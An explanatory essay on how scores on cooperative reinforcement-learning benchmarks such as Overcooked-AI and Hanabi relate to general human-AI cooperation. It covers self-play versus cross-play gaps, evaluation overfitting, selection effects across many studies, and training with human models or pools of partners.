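# Do Performance Gains in Human-AI Cooperation Transfer Beyond the Benchmark?

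## What does a score on a cooperative benchmark measure?

Researchers in human-AI cooperation try to build agents that work well with people toward a shared goal. An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game or task. Researchers mostly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays a game very many times and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to earn more points. They compare training methods on a benchmark, a fixed game with fixed scoring. Much of this work since 2019 has used two games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a kitchen game for two players, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a benchmark.

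Researchers typically present a new training method, test it on one of these games, and report a higher score than older methods reach. The score is usually undisputed, but it comes from particular partners in a particular game, and people who cite it tend to make the wider claim that the method makes agents better at cooperating. How far the score supports that claim depends on what the researchers averaged to get it and on what a point is worth.

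### The kitchen game

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a kitchen laid out on a grid, and the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. At each time step, each chef takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the tile in front of the chef. For example, a chef can take an onion from a dispenser or set it down on a counter. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps for it to cook. One of them then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points, and both players receive the same reward regardless of who did the work. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a game lasted 400 time steps, so a score of 200 means the pair served ten soups.

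Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, most of them meant to bring out a specific difficulty, and these became the standard set. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still reports its results on them.

Cramped Room is a small kitchen with one pot and one serving point. Either player can do every job, and the difficulty is avoiding collisions. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is closer to the onions and the other is closer to the serving area, so the pair does best if each sticks to the jobs that require less walking. In Coordination Ring, both players travel around a narrow loop between two opposite corners. They meet head-on if one walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise, so they need to walk in the same direction, but neither direction is better.

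Forced Coordination splits the kitchen in two. One player can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving area. They can make soup only by passing things across the counter between them. Counter Circuit has a counter in the middle with a walkway around it. Players can carry each onion around the counter, but passing onions over it to a partner on the other side is quicker. That plan is not obvious, and it fails if the partner doesn't collect the onions.

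Only some of these kitchens require a partner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses Forced Coordination as its example of required cooperation and Counter Circuit as its example of a kitchen where one player could do the whole job while the other stands idle. In a kitchen like Counter Circuit, a pair can earn a fair number of points without cooperating at all. When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their records of human play, they threw out games that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone, which they put at 220 points in Cramped Room and 180 in Counter Circuit for games of about 1,200 time steps.

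Biswas and colleagues tried to measure cooperation directly. They counted how often one player's action made the other's possible, for example when one chef put an onion on the counter and the other picked it up. An exchange counted only if the object was later used toward the goal and the players had not merely passed it back and forth. Leading agents, paired with both human participants and models of human play, often earned high rewards with few such exchanges, and higher rewards did not reliably mean better teaming. A pair can score well because the person works around an unhelpful agent. The score measures soups served, so readers have to infer cooperation from it, and that inference is safer in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit.

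Scores also depend on settings that vary between studies. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) keeps the five layouts but awards 1 point per dish, so twelve soups are worth 12 points there and 240 in a study that awards 20 per soup. Its games last 1,000 time steps. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of strategic games for models that process images and text, includes an Overcooked variant in which games last 50 time steps and soups cook in 5.

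### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who win or lose together. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold four cards each, or five when only two or three people play, and they can see everyone's hand except their own. They try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint names a colour or a rank and identifies every matching card in one other player's hand. Each hint uses one of the eight information tokens the team starts with, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not come next in its colour, the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores one point for every card in the stacks, up to 25, but under the published rules a team that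 loses all three lives scores zero. Some researchers let such teams keep their points, so comparing Hanabi scores too requires checking how each study scored its games.

Both players see the whole kitchen in Overcooked-AI, but Hanabi players depend on hints from each other. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore also infer information from a partner's choice of hint. To do this, they rely on conventions, which are arbitrary choices that work only if both partners make them. Walking clockwise in Overcooked-AI's Coordination Ring is also a convention.

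### Who the partner is

An agent's score depends heavily on its partner because cooperation relies on shared conventions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a small game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one. An agent that trains with a copy of itself settles on a lever and then scores 1 every time. A second agent trained separately in the same way also settles on a lever, but the two agents have only a one in ten chance of matching. Each has learned a good convention, but the other usually doesn't share it.

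Hu and colleagues then lower the reward for one lever to 0.9. An agent trained with a copy of itself never learns to pull that lever, because the other nine give a higher reward. But it is the only lever that two strangers can single out. If both pull it, they get 0.9 each time, compared with an expected 0.11 from guessing among the other nine. So the best choice with a stranger can be one that looks worse in training.

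Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with its training teammate. Cross-play means teaming up agents that trained separately, usually with the same method but different random starting points ("seeds"). The difference between the two scores is the SP-XP gap, and it can be large. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with a method called SAD, varying the network design as well as the seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another.

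The gap also varies a good deal within one benchmark. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents per layout in self-play with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then tested every pairing over 500 games:

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | SP-XP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 |
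| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 |
| Mean of the five | 223 | 166 | 57 |

In two of the five kitchens, a stranger does as well as a training partner. In Counter Circuit, most pairs of strangers do badly or fail outright. The mean of 57 is close to the result for Forced Coordination but doesn't describe the other four kitchens well.

Researchers have two names for the problem of playing with strangers, and they don't always distinguish between them. Zero-shot coordination, in the strict sense that Hu and colleagues gave it, is the problem of choosing a learning algorithm for several designers to agree on when they build agents independently and cannot confer about strategy. Each agent is tested with a partner from a separate run of the same algorithm, and the two get no practice together. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*,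 Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalized one version of this problem, in which players share an algorithm but no labels for their actions. They proved that the best solution still has to break some ties arbitrarily. Zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out arbitrary choices, so they concluded that the formal problem does not capture this aim, and they offered only an informal replacement.

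Many later papers use the term "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to collaboration with any unseen partner, human or AI.

Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader idea than zero-shot coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of cooperation between language models, traces it to Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and to a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as collaborating with new teammates without prior coordination. According to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), the partner in zero-shot coordination comes from the same algorithm, while in ad hoc play it may come from any algorithm, with people as one special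 case. Hu and colleagues add that ad hoc teamwork usually lets an agent learn about its teammate as they go. The ad hoc test that Bard and colleagues proposed for Hanabi allows for this by giving the agent records of ten games that its future teammates played among themselves, before it plays a single game with them. These teammates come from a pool that researchers keep out of training.

A good score in strict zero-shot coordination may not mean that an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out that all runs of a method may happen to learn the same habit, such as always rotating clockwise. Those agents would get high cross-play scores but could still be unable to coordinate with anyone who rotates the other way. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents from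 different algorithms.

### The score as an average

All these tests fit one formula. Write S(A, P, M) for the score of agent A with partner P in environment M, where M includes the layout:

S(A, P, M) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_H]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the points the team earns at each time step, H is the last step of the game, and E is the expected value, the average over everything left to chance, including the shuffle of the deck, the starting positions and any randomness in how the two players act. This quantity is the expected return. Jha and colleagues and Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use essentially this definition. In both papers, varying M changes the starting arrangement of the kitchen but not the rules. The notation also covers different games, although their points have no common unit.

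Self-play is then S(A, A, M), and cross-play is S(A, A′, M), where A′ is an agent from another run. Researchers can't observe S exactly, so they estimate it from many games. Carroll and colleagues averaged 100 games for their reinforcement learning agents and reported standard errors over five training seeds.

A published result is an average of such scores over the partners and layouts that the researchers happened to use. With n partners and k layouts it is

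(1/nk) × the sum of S(A, Pᵢ, Mⱼ) over all i and j.

To say that an agent "cooperates well" is to make a claim about a different average, the expected value of S(A, P, M) over the whole range of partners and layouts the agent might meet. Jha and colleagues describe the range of partners as something like the distribution of people an agent might need to help. The published average is a fair estimate of the general one if the tested partners and layouts resemble a sample from those ranges, which is hard to argue for the usual study. Carroll and colleagues chose their kitchens to isolate particular difficulties. That is a sensible experimental design, but it provides little evidence of how common each difficulty is elsewhere. For each layout they used one simulated partner, a human proxy program trained on records of people playing in that kitchen. Playing a thousand games instead of the hundred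 they played would have given a more precise average for that partner in that kitchen, but no information about other partners or kitchens.

A mean score over the five layouts does not always describe a single agent. Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for each layout, and Jha and colleagues did the same for the older methods they used as comparisons. Such a method's mean combines the scores of five groups of agents, each tested on the layout it was trained on. The mean is useful for judging how well the training procedure works when someone reruns it for every new layout, but it doesn't measure how well an agent copes when the layout changes.

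### Four kinds of test

A tested agent may or may not know its partner from training, and it may or may not know the layout. That gives four cells:

| | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | Self-play in the training kitchen | Self-play in a kitchen held out of training |
| **New partner** | Cross-play, human proxies or people, in the training kitchen | Cross-play, human proxies or people, in a held-out kitchen |

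The usual Overcooked study reports results for the lower left cell and includes the upper left one for reference. Zhang and colleagues say that there are over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked and that almost all of them deal only with the range of partners. They don't explain how they counted, and their own method varies both partners and kitchens, so they have some reason to stress the contrast. But the pattern they describe does match the standard procedure in the papers covered here. Results for the upper right cell come mostly from related research on agents that train in automatically generated environments. Jha and colleagues note that these agents are typically tested with the same team they trained with.

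The lower right cell comes closest to what people usually mean by a cooperative agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a household robot, which has to help many people in many homes. Only a few studies fall in this cell, including those by Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

Both distinctions are less sharp than they look in the table. A new partner could be an agent that differs from the tested one only in its random seed, or a person who has never played a video game. Hanabi fits the table awkwardly because it has no layouts. Every game uses the same deck in a shuffled order, and the closest equivalent to a new kitchen is a different number of players or a variant with fewer colours. Hanabi results can therefore provide a lot of evidence about new partners but almost none about the right-hand column.

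### Score, gain and ranking

Someone who asks whether a result "transfers" from one cell to another may mean the raw score, the gain over a baseline (the older method used for comparison), or the ranking of the methods. For methods A and B, the gain is S(A, P, M) − S(B, P, M), and its sign gives the ranking. If the new cell is harder for every method, the raw score can fall sharply while the gain persists. The gain can also shrink to almost nothing without changing the ranking.

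An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose two methods produce the following scores in Overcooked-AI:

| Test | Method A | Method B | Gain of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner, familiar layout | 240 | 200 | +40 |
| New partner, familiar layout | 180 | 150 | +30 |
| Familiar partner, new layout | 20 | 140 | −120 |
| New partner, new layout | 10 | 110 | −100 |

When the partner changes, A's raw score drops by a quarter, from 240 to 180, so the score has not transferred. A's gain over B falls from 40 points to 30, but A still ranks above B and is still 20 percent ahead. A researcher who ran the usual study would see the second row and could truthfully report that A beats B by 20 percent with partners neither has met.

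In the new kitchens the ranking reverses, because A has learned where things are in one particular room and B has learned something more portable. Both reports would be correct, and which method is better "in general" depends on how often the kitchen is new. Suppose that every partner is a stranger and that a share w of the kitchens is new. A's average lead over B is then 30 × (1 − w) − 100 × w, or 30 − 130w, which reaches zero at w = 3/13, about 23 percent. If the agents will meet a new kitchen more often than that, B is the better choice, but the researcher could not have learned this from the second row.

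The size of a gain also depends on how much room there is to improve. In Gessler and colleagues' results, plain self-play agents already do as well with strangers as with training partners in two kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. A method that helps agents deal with strangers can show little improvement there. If it adds nothing in those two kitchens and 50 points in each of the other three, its mean gain over the five is 30. A different choice of kitchens would have produced a different figure for the same method.

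Reversals like the invented one do occur. Jha and colleagues compared their own method with E3T, which is trained separately for each kitchen. E3T scored higher with human partners in kitchens that only E3T had trained in. But with artificial partners on 100 new layouts, E3T scored zero, while their method still delivered soup.

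## Why is it a risk that so many studies use the same few environments?

In Jha and colleagues' test, the E3T agents that scored zero on 100 new layouts had each learned one kitchen and overfitted to it. A research field can also overfit to its benchmark, even if every paper is sound. Many groups test ideas in the same five kitchens and publish the ones that score well, and other groups build on those. After some years, the surviving methods are a mix of better ones and ones that happen to suit those kitchens.

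These problems call for different tests. Researchers can check whether an agent has overfitted to its layout by putting the finished agent in a new kitchen. To check whether the field has overfitted to its benchmark, they have to train new agents in a new kitchen with the benchmark's highest-ranked methods and see whether the ranking holds. E3T's zero came from finished agents, so it doesn't show whether E3T would still beat its rivals if it were trained afresh on each of the 100 layouts.

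### Fitting and overfitting

Reinforcement learning researchers discussed this problem years before Overcooked-AI existed. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, a 2011 paper by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, defined evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation but not in the "target distribution", the range of conditions the evaluation is supposed to represent. The paper separated two forms. In data overfitting, what the agent has learned suits one set of data but fails on fresh data from the same environment. In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself suits one environment but does badly in others its designer intended it for.

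Their example of environment overfitting uses Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an agent has to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The best policy is well known, so a designer could write it into the agent, which would then outscore every agent that has to learn the task. The score would be correct, but it would measure the designer's knowledge of Mountain Car.

In real cases, this bias is less blatant and, according to Whiteson and colleagues, usually unintentional. They traced it to the simulator. Because a simulator produces unlimited data, researchers can test an agent on fresh data every time, which mostly prevents data overfitting. But designers can also use the simulator to try as many learning rates and other settings as they like before the official test, so their choices reflect detailed knowledge of the test environment. In an earlier paper, *Generalized Domains for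 Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, they had complained that many published results come from a very small set of environments and often represent the best settings found after ad hoc tuning.

Specializing an algorithm is sometimes appropriate. Whiteson and colleagues call it fitting when a designer tailors an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of performance elsewhere, and they consider this desirable. They call it overfitting when the designer tailors the algorithm to the test at the expense of the target. A company that will only ever run a robot in one warehouse should tune it to that warehouse. But making soup in Counter Circuit has no practical value, so results there matter mainly for what they imply about other environments.

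They proposed drawing the test environments at random from a defined range. In one competition, for example, agents had to hover a helicopter in wind whose speed changed from trial to trial, so designers could not prepare for a single wind speed. In what they call the open version, designers know the range but not which environments will come up, so they may tailor their agents to that range even if it poorly matches the real one. In the secret version, designers see only a few sample environments. This protects better but requires a trusted third party, and Whiteson and colleagues doubted that anyone could keep the range secret long enough to compare methods published years apart. Since 2019, every designer has been able to practise on the exact five Overcooked kitchens used for testing, so that benchmark has neither form of protection.

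Whiteson and colleagues modelled a single designer facing a single evaluator. They accepted that results from one environment can still be meaningful if designers make a good-faith effort to ignore what they know about it. That effort doesn't help when methods become fitted to the environment through selection across a field. Even if a hundred designers each picked their method without looking at the kitchens, the method that scored best would still tend to be one that suits those kitchens.

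### How concentrated the research is

The best counts come from cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the wider field in which several agents learn to work as a team. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) manually recorded how 75 papers published from 2016 to early 2022 tested their methods. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of agents fights enemy units from a video game, appears in 37 of the papers. The multi-agent particle environment (MPE), a set of simple tasks such as chasing prey or spreading out over landmarks, appears in 33. The next most common category, matrix games, appears in nine. The papers used 29 environments in total, but SMAC and MPE account for about 67 percent of the evaluation data that Gorsane and colleagues collected.

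Of the 75 papers, 37 tested in only one environment, and 13 used only SMAC. Most papers used several scenarios within an environment, but Gorsane and colleagues note that researchers commonly train and test on the same SMAC map, so using several maps usually means repeating a narrow test.

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found that the same two environments were still the most used. Singh and colleagues consider both overfitted. The evidence is clearest for SMAC's original version. According to Gorsane and colleagues, the best reported win rates on most of the popular maps had reached or approached 100 percent by 2021. This could reflect real progress, but these maps can no longer separate good methods from better ones. Singh and colleagues also relay a more worrying finding by SMAC's own designers. Because the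 original version contains no randomness, an agent can solve it by memorizing what to do at each time step, without reacting to anything it sees. The designers have since released a second version to fix this.

Neither survey gives a count for Overcooked, which is not among the four most common environments that Gorsane and colleagues list. Zhang and colleagues estimate over 700 papers for Overcooked but don't explain the figure, so it is best read as "several hundred".

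New work still concentrates on the partner. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) presents IAD, a method that learns a handful of distinct skills and switches between them to suit the partner. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) presents a related method, PASD. Each agent trains with a pool of 16 simulated partners and then plays with a separate pool, with a human proxy and with people, all in the five standard kitchens. PASD's stated focus is adapting to partners within a single environment, so it is not presented as a solution to the problem of new kitchens.

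These two papers count as one example of the practice because they come from the same group and report identical scores for the older methods. Their average scores with human participants also match to the nearest point, for IAD in one paper and PASD in the other, although one study had 24 valid participants and the other 19. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree*, also from 2026 but from a different group, reports its results on the standard layouts too.

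Sharing a benchmark lets researchers compare their results directly and gives them less freedom to choose a flattering test. Gorsane and colleagues showed how much that freedom can matter. They took the original SMAC results for four algorithms on 14 maps, where QMIX had clearly beaten a simpler algorithm, VDN. Then they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, which is a typical selection in the literature. On those six, QMIX and VDN performed equally well and VDN learned faster, so a researcher who wanted to argue for VDN could have done so with a set of maps that looked reasonable.

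Overcooked researchers who report results for all five kitchens avoid this problem. But every method is then tested in the same five kitchens, so their peculiarities influence the whole field in the same direction. Gorsane and colleagues recommend a standard protocol that includes both fixed sets of maps and more than one environment. They also cite a warning that automatically generated tests can make research less precise.

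### How large a lead can selection produce?

Suppose 20 groups each propose a method for Overcooked, and all 20 methods are equally good in general. Averaged over every kitchen they might meet, they would earn the same score. In any one kitchen, though, each method does a bit better or worse than its average, because its details happen to suit that room or not. Write the score of method i in kitchen M as

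Sᵢ(M) = μ + aᵢ(M)

where μ is the general level that all the methods share and aᵢ(M) is the layout-specific advantage. Let these advantages be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, which is half a soup.

Suppose we test all 20 methods in one kitchen and pick the winner. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the winner's expected lead over the average method is 10 × 1.87, or about 19 points, which is almost a whole soup. In a new kitchen, the winner's advantage is drawn afresh and is zero on average, so we should expect none of the lead to carry over.

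The winner in this example really is better in that kitchen, and nobody has tuned or misreported anything. Running more games, testing for significance, or having another lab repeat the experiment in the same kitchen would therefore support the winner's lead without exposing the problem.

The result would also look like progress. If the groups published one after another, the expected best score would rise from the common level to 19 points above it. The record would be broken two or three times, each time by less than 19 points. Once all 20 methods were published, the winner would lead the runner-up by about 5 points on average. Readers would see a series of modest, repeatable improvements even though the methods had not improved at all.

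The expected lead depends on how many methods compete and how many kitchens the researchers average over:

| Equally good methods | Winner's lead over the average method, one kitchen | Winner's lead, mean of five kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | 19 | 8 |
| 100 | 25 | 11 |

Averaging over five kitchens reduces the problem a good deal, because a method is unlikely to be lucky in all of them, but doesn't remove it. With 20 methods, a lead of 8 points remains, and none of it carries over to a sixth kitchen. The number of methods matters less than one might expect, but it is probably large. If one in seven of the papers in Zhang and colleagues' estimate tested a new method on the five kitchens, the field has already compared about 100 methods.

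Methods do differ in general quality, of course, and then part of the lead is real. Let general quality also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation g, and call the standard deviation of the layout-specific part s. The share of the winner's lead that carries over to a new kitchen is, on average,

g² / (g² + s²)

If both are 10 points, half of the lead carries over to other kitchens. If general quality varies by only 5 points, the share drops to 20 percent. A winner among 20 methods would then lead by about 21 points in the test kitchen and 4 elsewhere. Averaging over five kitchens raises the share to 56 percent. So choosing the winner by its test score overstates its lead most when the competing methods are close in quality and the kitchens are few.

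The standard deviation of 10 is an assumption based on little data. Ahmad and colleagues' two methods offer a rough check, since their identical baseline scores suggest that both were tested with the same partners. IAD scores higher than PASD by 14 points in Coordination Ring, 7 in Cramped Room and 3 in Counter Circuit, but lower by 5 in Asymmetric Advantages and 3 in Forced Coordination. The average difference is 3 points in IAD's favour, and the spread around it implies a layout-specific standard deviation of 5 or 6 points for each method. Some of that spread must come from chance in training. With a standard deviation of 5 or 6, the winner among 20 equally good methods would lead by around 10 points in a single layout instead of 19. But IAD and PASD are closely related, and less similar methods probably differ more from layout to layout.

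Selection also happens within a single study. Ahmad and colleagues vary some settings, such as the learning rate, between kitchens, and they give the agent six skills in four of the kitchens and five skills in Forced Coordination. If a researcher tries 20 settings in a kitchen and keeps the best one, the selection effect is the same as when choosing the best of 20 methods. This is fair if the claim is that the method works when tuned for each new kitchen. But then the older methods need the same amount of tuning, and anyone using the method in a sixth kitchen has to tune it again to expect a similar score.

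### The evidence from image classification

This risk is hypothetical so far, and the best evidence that it may not happen comes from image classification, where researchers used the same few test sets for most of a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether the field had overfitted two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a broad range of existing models on them.

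Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet when the models were tested on new images. But models that had done better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones, and their gains over weaker models were, if anything, larger. If researchers had merely been selecting models that suited the old images, the best models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of reusing the same test had done little damage.

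This is a serious objection to the worry about Overcooked because it shows that a field can use one benchmark heavily and still make progress that holds up on a new test. The existence of several hundred Overcooked papers does not by itself mean that their rankings are worthless.

But the reassurance depends on how the test sets were built. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would score within about 0.3 percentage points of that on most samples of this size. The best of 20 equally good models would therefore lead the average by only roughly 0.6 points, all of it luck. The real differences between models from different years were far larger. In the formula above, s was tiny and g was large, so nearly all of the lead could be expected to carry over.

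An Overcooked study tests agents in five kitchens, so its sample size for a claim about kitchens in general is five, however many games the agents play. For a claim about partners, the sample size is the number of partners who behave differently from one another, which can be as low as one per kitchen. With samples this small, a method can easily score best because it suits the particular kitchens and partners in the test.

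The kind of change also matters. Recht and colleagues replaced the images but kept the task. The correct label for a new photograph of a dog is still "dog", so whatever helped a model recognize the old dogs will mostly help with the new ones. This was a check for what Whiteson and colleagues call data overfitting. The closest equivalent in Overcooked is to play again in the same kitchen with new partners from the same source. Ahmad and colleagues did this by building a second pool of partners with the procedure that had produced the training pool. The image classification results give some reason to expect rankings to hold under this kind of change.

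There is much less reason to expect performance gains to survive a change of kitchen or a different sort of partner, because the right action can change too, as the right walking direction does in Coordination Ring. A method that speeds up training by settling early on one routine could therefore gain points in a test with familiar partners and lose them with strangers. In the selection example, the winner's advantage in a new kitchen was assumed to be zero on average. If the same trait helps in the test and hurts elsewhere, the winner would tend to fall below the average method in a new kitchen, and the ranking could reverse.

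To run a study like Recht and colleagues' in Overcooked, researchers would design a new set of kitchens by Carroll and colleagues' original criteria, retrain every published method in each one with equal tuning, and compare the resulting ranking with the benchmark ranking. If the ranking stayed the same, that would show that selection on the five original kitchens had done little harm. It would not show how the methods compare with different kinds of partners or in another game.

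## Do gains carry over to partners the agent was not trained with?

Most tests of transfer keep the layout fixed and change only the partner. Agents trained by plain self-play usually do badly on these tests because of how they learn.

### How self-play settles on a convention

In Coordination Ring, two chefs need to walk the same way round a narrow loop. To simplify, suppose each chef picks a direction once, and the pair earns 1 point if the directions match. At the start of training, the agent's network has random values, so it picks clockwise with probability p near one half. Its partner is a copy, so it also picks clockwise with probability p. Choosing clockwise therefore earns p points on average, and choosing anticlockwise earns 1 − p.

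Suppose p starts at 0.51. Walking clockwise scores slightly better, so the learning algorithm raises p. The partner is a copy, so it also walks clockwise more often, which makes clockwise score better still. After enough games, p is close to 1. If p starts at 0.49, the same process takes it close to 0. Two agents trained by the same method can therefore learn opposite conventions just because their random starting values differed. Each agent scores perfectly with its own copy, but about half of all pairings between agents trained separately end in a collision.

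Strangers match less often when they have more options. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number from the letter. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and either player can bail out for 0. There are 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers, and a pair that trained together can earn all 16 points with any of them. If Bob meets an Alice whose code is picked at random from the 24 and keeps using his own, he guesses right a quarter of the time on average, and the pair scores −8 on average.

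Bob could do much better, because he sees the true number after every round. Once he has seen three different letters, he knows Alice's whole code. But in self-play his partner always used the code he already knew, so he never practiced working out a different one or got any reward for it.

Self-play had produced agents that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success was a poor guide to cooperation. When one player's loss is the other's gain, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their example, an agent that expects 3 points gets 7 because its opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for 8 points, but they get 1 because its partner errs.

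### Training with an imitation of people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents do better with people after training with a model that imitates people. They recorded about 16 games per kitchen between pairs of people and split the records in half. They trained a program on one half to predict what a person would do in each situation, which is known as behaviour cloning, and had a reinforcement learning agent practise with it. They used the other half to train the human proxy, a second model that stood in for a person in the test. The agent usually began in self-play and gradually moved to practising with the human model. When it had a capable partner from the start, it tended to let the partner do the work.

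They compared this human-model agent with one agent trained by self-play and another trained by population-based training. In their version of population-based training, three agents practised with one another, and a copy of the best agent with slightly altered settings regularly replaced the worst.

The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. With the human proxy, they struggled to match a simple imitation program that had not been trained for reward. Some of that drop in score was unavoidable because the proxy played worse than a trained agent. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained an agent directly with the proxy to estimate what score was achievable with it. The human-model agent came closer to that score than the self-play and population agents.

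Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The human-model agent scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other two agents in the rest. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, a person paired with this agent did better than two people playing together. They attributed the agent's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to the human model, which imitated people very badly in those kitchens.

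The gain carried over to real people but was smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same path to the serving area, even if someone stood in the way, and participants learned to stay clear. The agents in the human study had also trained with slightly older settings than those in the simulations, so the two gains are not strictly comparable.

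The statistical evidence is also weak. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of the roughly 300 games, mostly because participants had been testing the agent's limits instead of making soup. With those games included, the lead over the population agent was still significant, but the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

In one of their experiments, a gain disappeared after a very small change of partner. They built a planning program that searched for the best actions given an exact model of its partner. It did well when the model was right. When they gave it the imitation built from one half of the records but paired it with the proxy built from the other half, it got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing, even though both imitations came from the same collection of games in the same kitchens. Both imitations also acted without randomness in this experiment, so nothing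 broke a loop once a pair entered it.

### Training with a pool of partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without human records, using a larger variety of artificial partners instead. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages. They first trained 32 agents in self-play from different seeds and saved copies of each, called checkpoints, as it improved. They kept three checkpoints per agent, for a pool of 96 partners: the untrained one, one that earned about half the final reward, and the finished one. In the second stage, they froze the pool and trained a new agent with partners drawn from it at random. Because the frozen partners no longer learned, the new agent had to adapt to them.

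Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions. If some walk clockwise and others anticlockwise, an agent that insists on one direction will keep colliding, so it does better by watching where its partner is going. The earlier checkpoints add different levels of skill, which is useful because people stand still or forget a pot more often than fully trained self-play agents do. These checkpoints require no extra training, because the agents pass through these stages anyway.

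To measure how much the earlier checkpoints help, Strouse and colleagues trained a version of FCP with finished partners only. These are the average numbers of soups per game of 540 time steps, across the five kitchens:

| Test partner | With earlier checkpoints | Finished partners only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
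| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 |

The partners in the last two rows come from much the same procedure as the training pool, so these rows are easier tests than they look. The gain also holds with the human proxy, which is a different kind of partner, and with real people, where the full version again delivered significantly more soups.

Varying the partners' skill levels seems to matter more than adding seeds. According to the appendix of *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, FCP with four seeds, or 12 partners including checkpoints, served 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for FCP with 32 fully trained partners. With checkpoints included, going from four seeds to 32 raised the figure to 10.6, and 128 seeds added almost nothing more.

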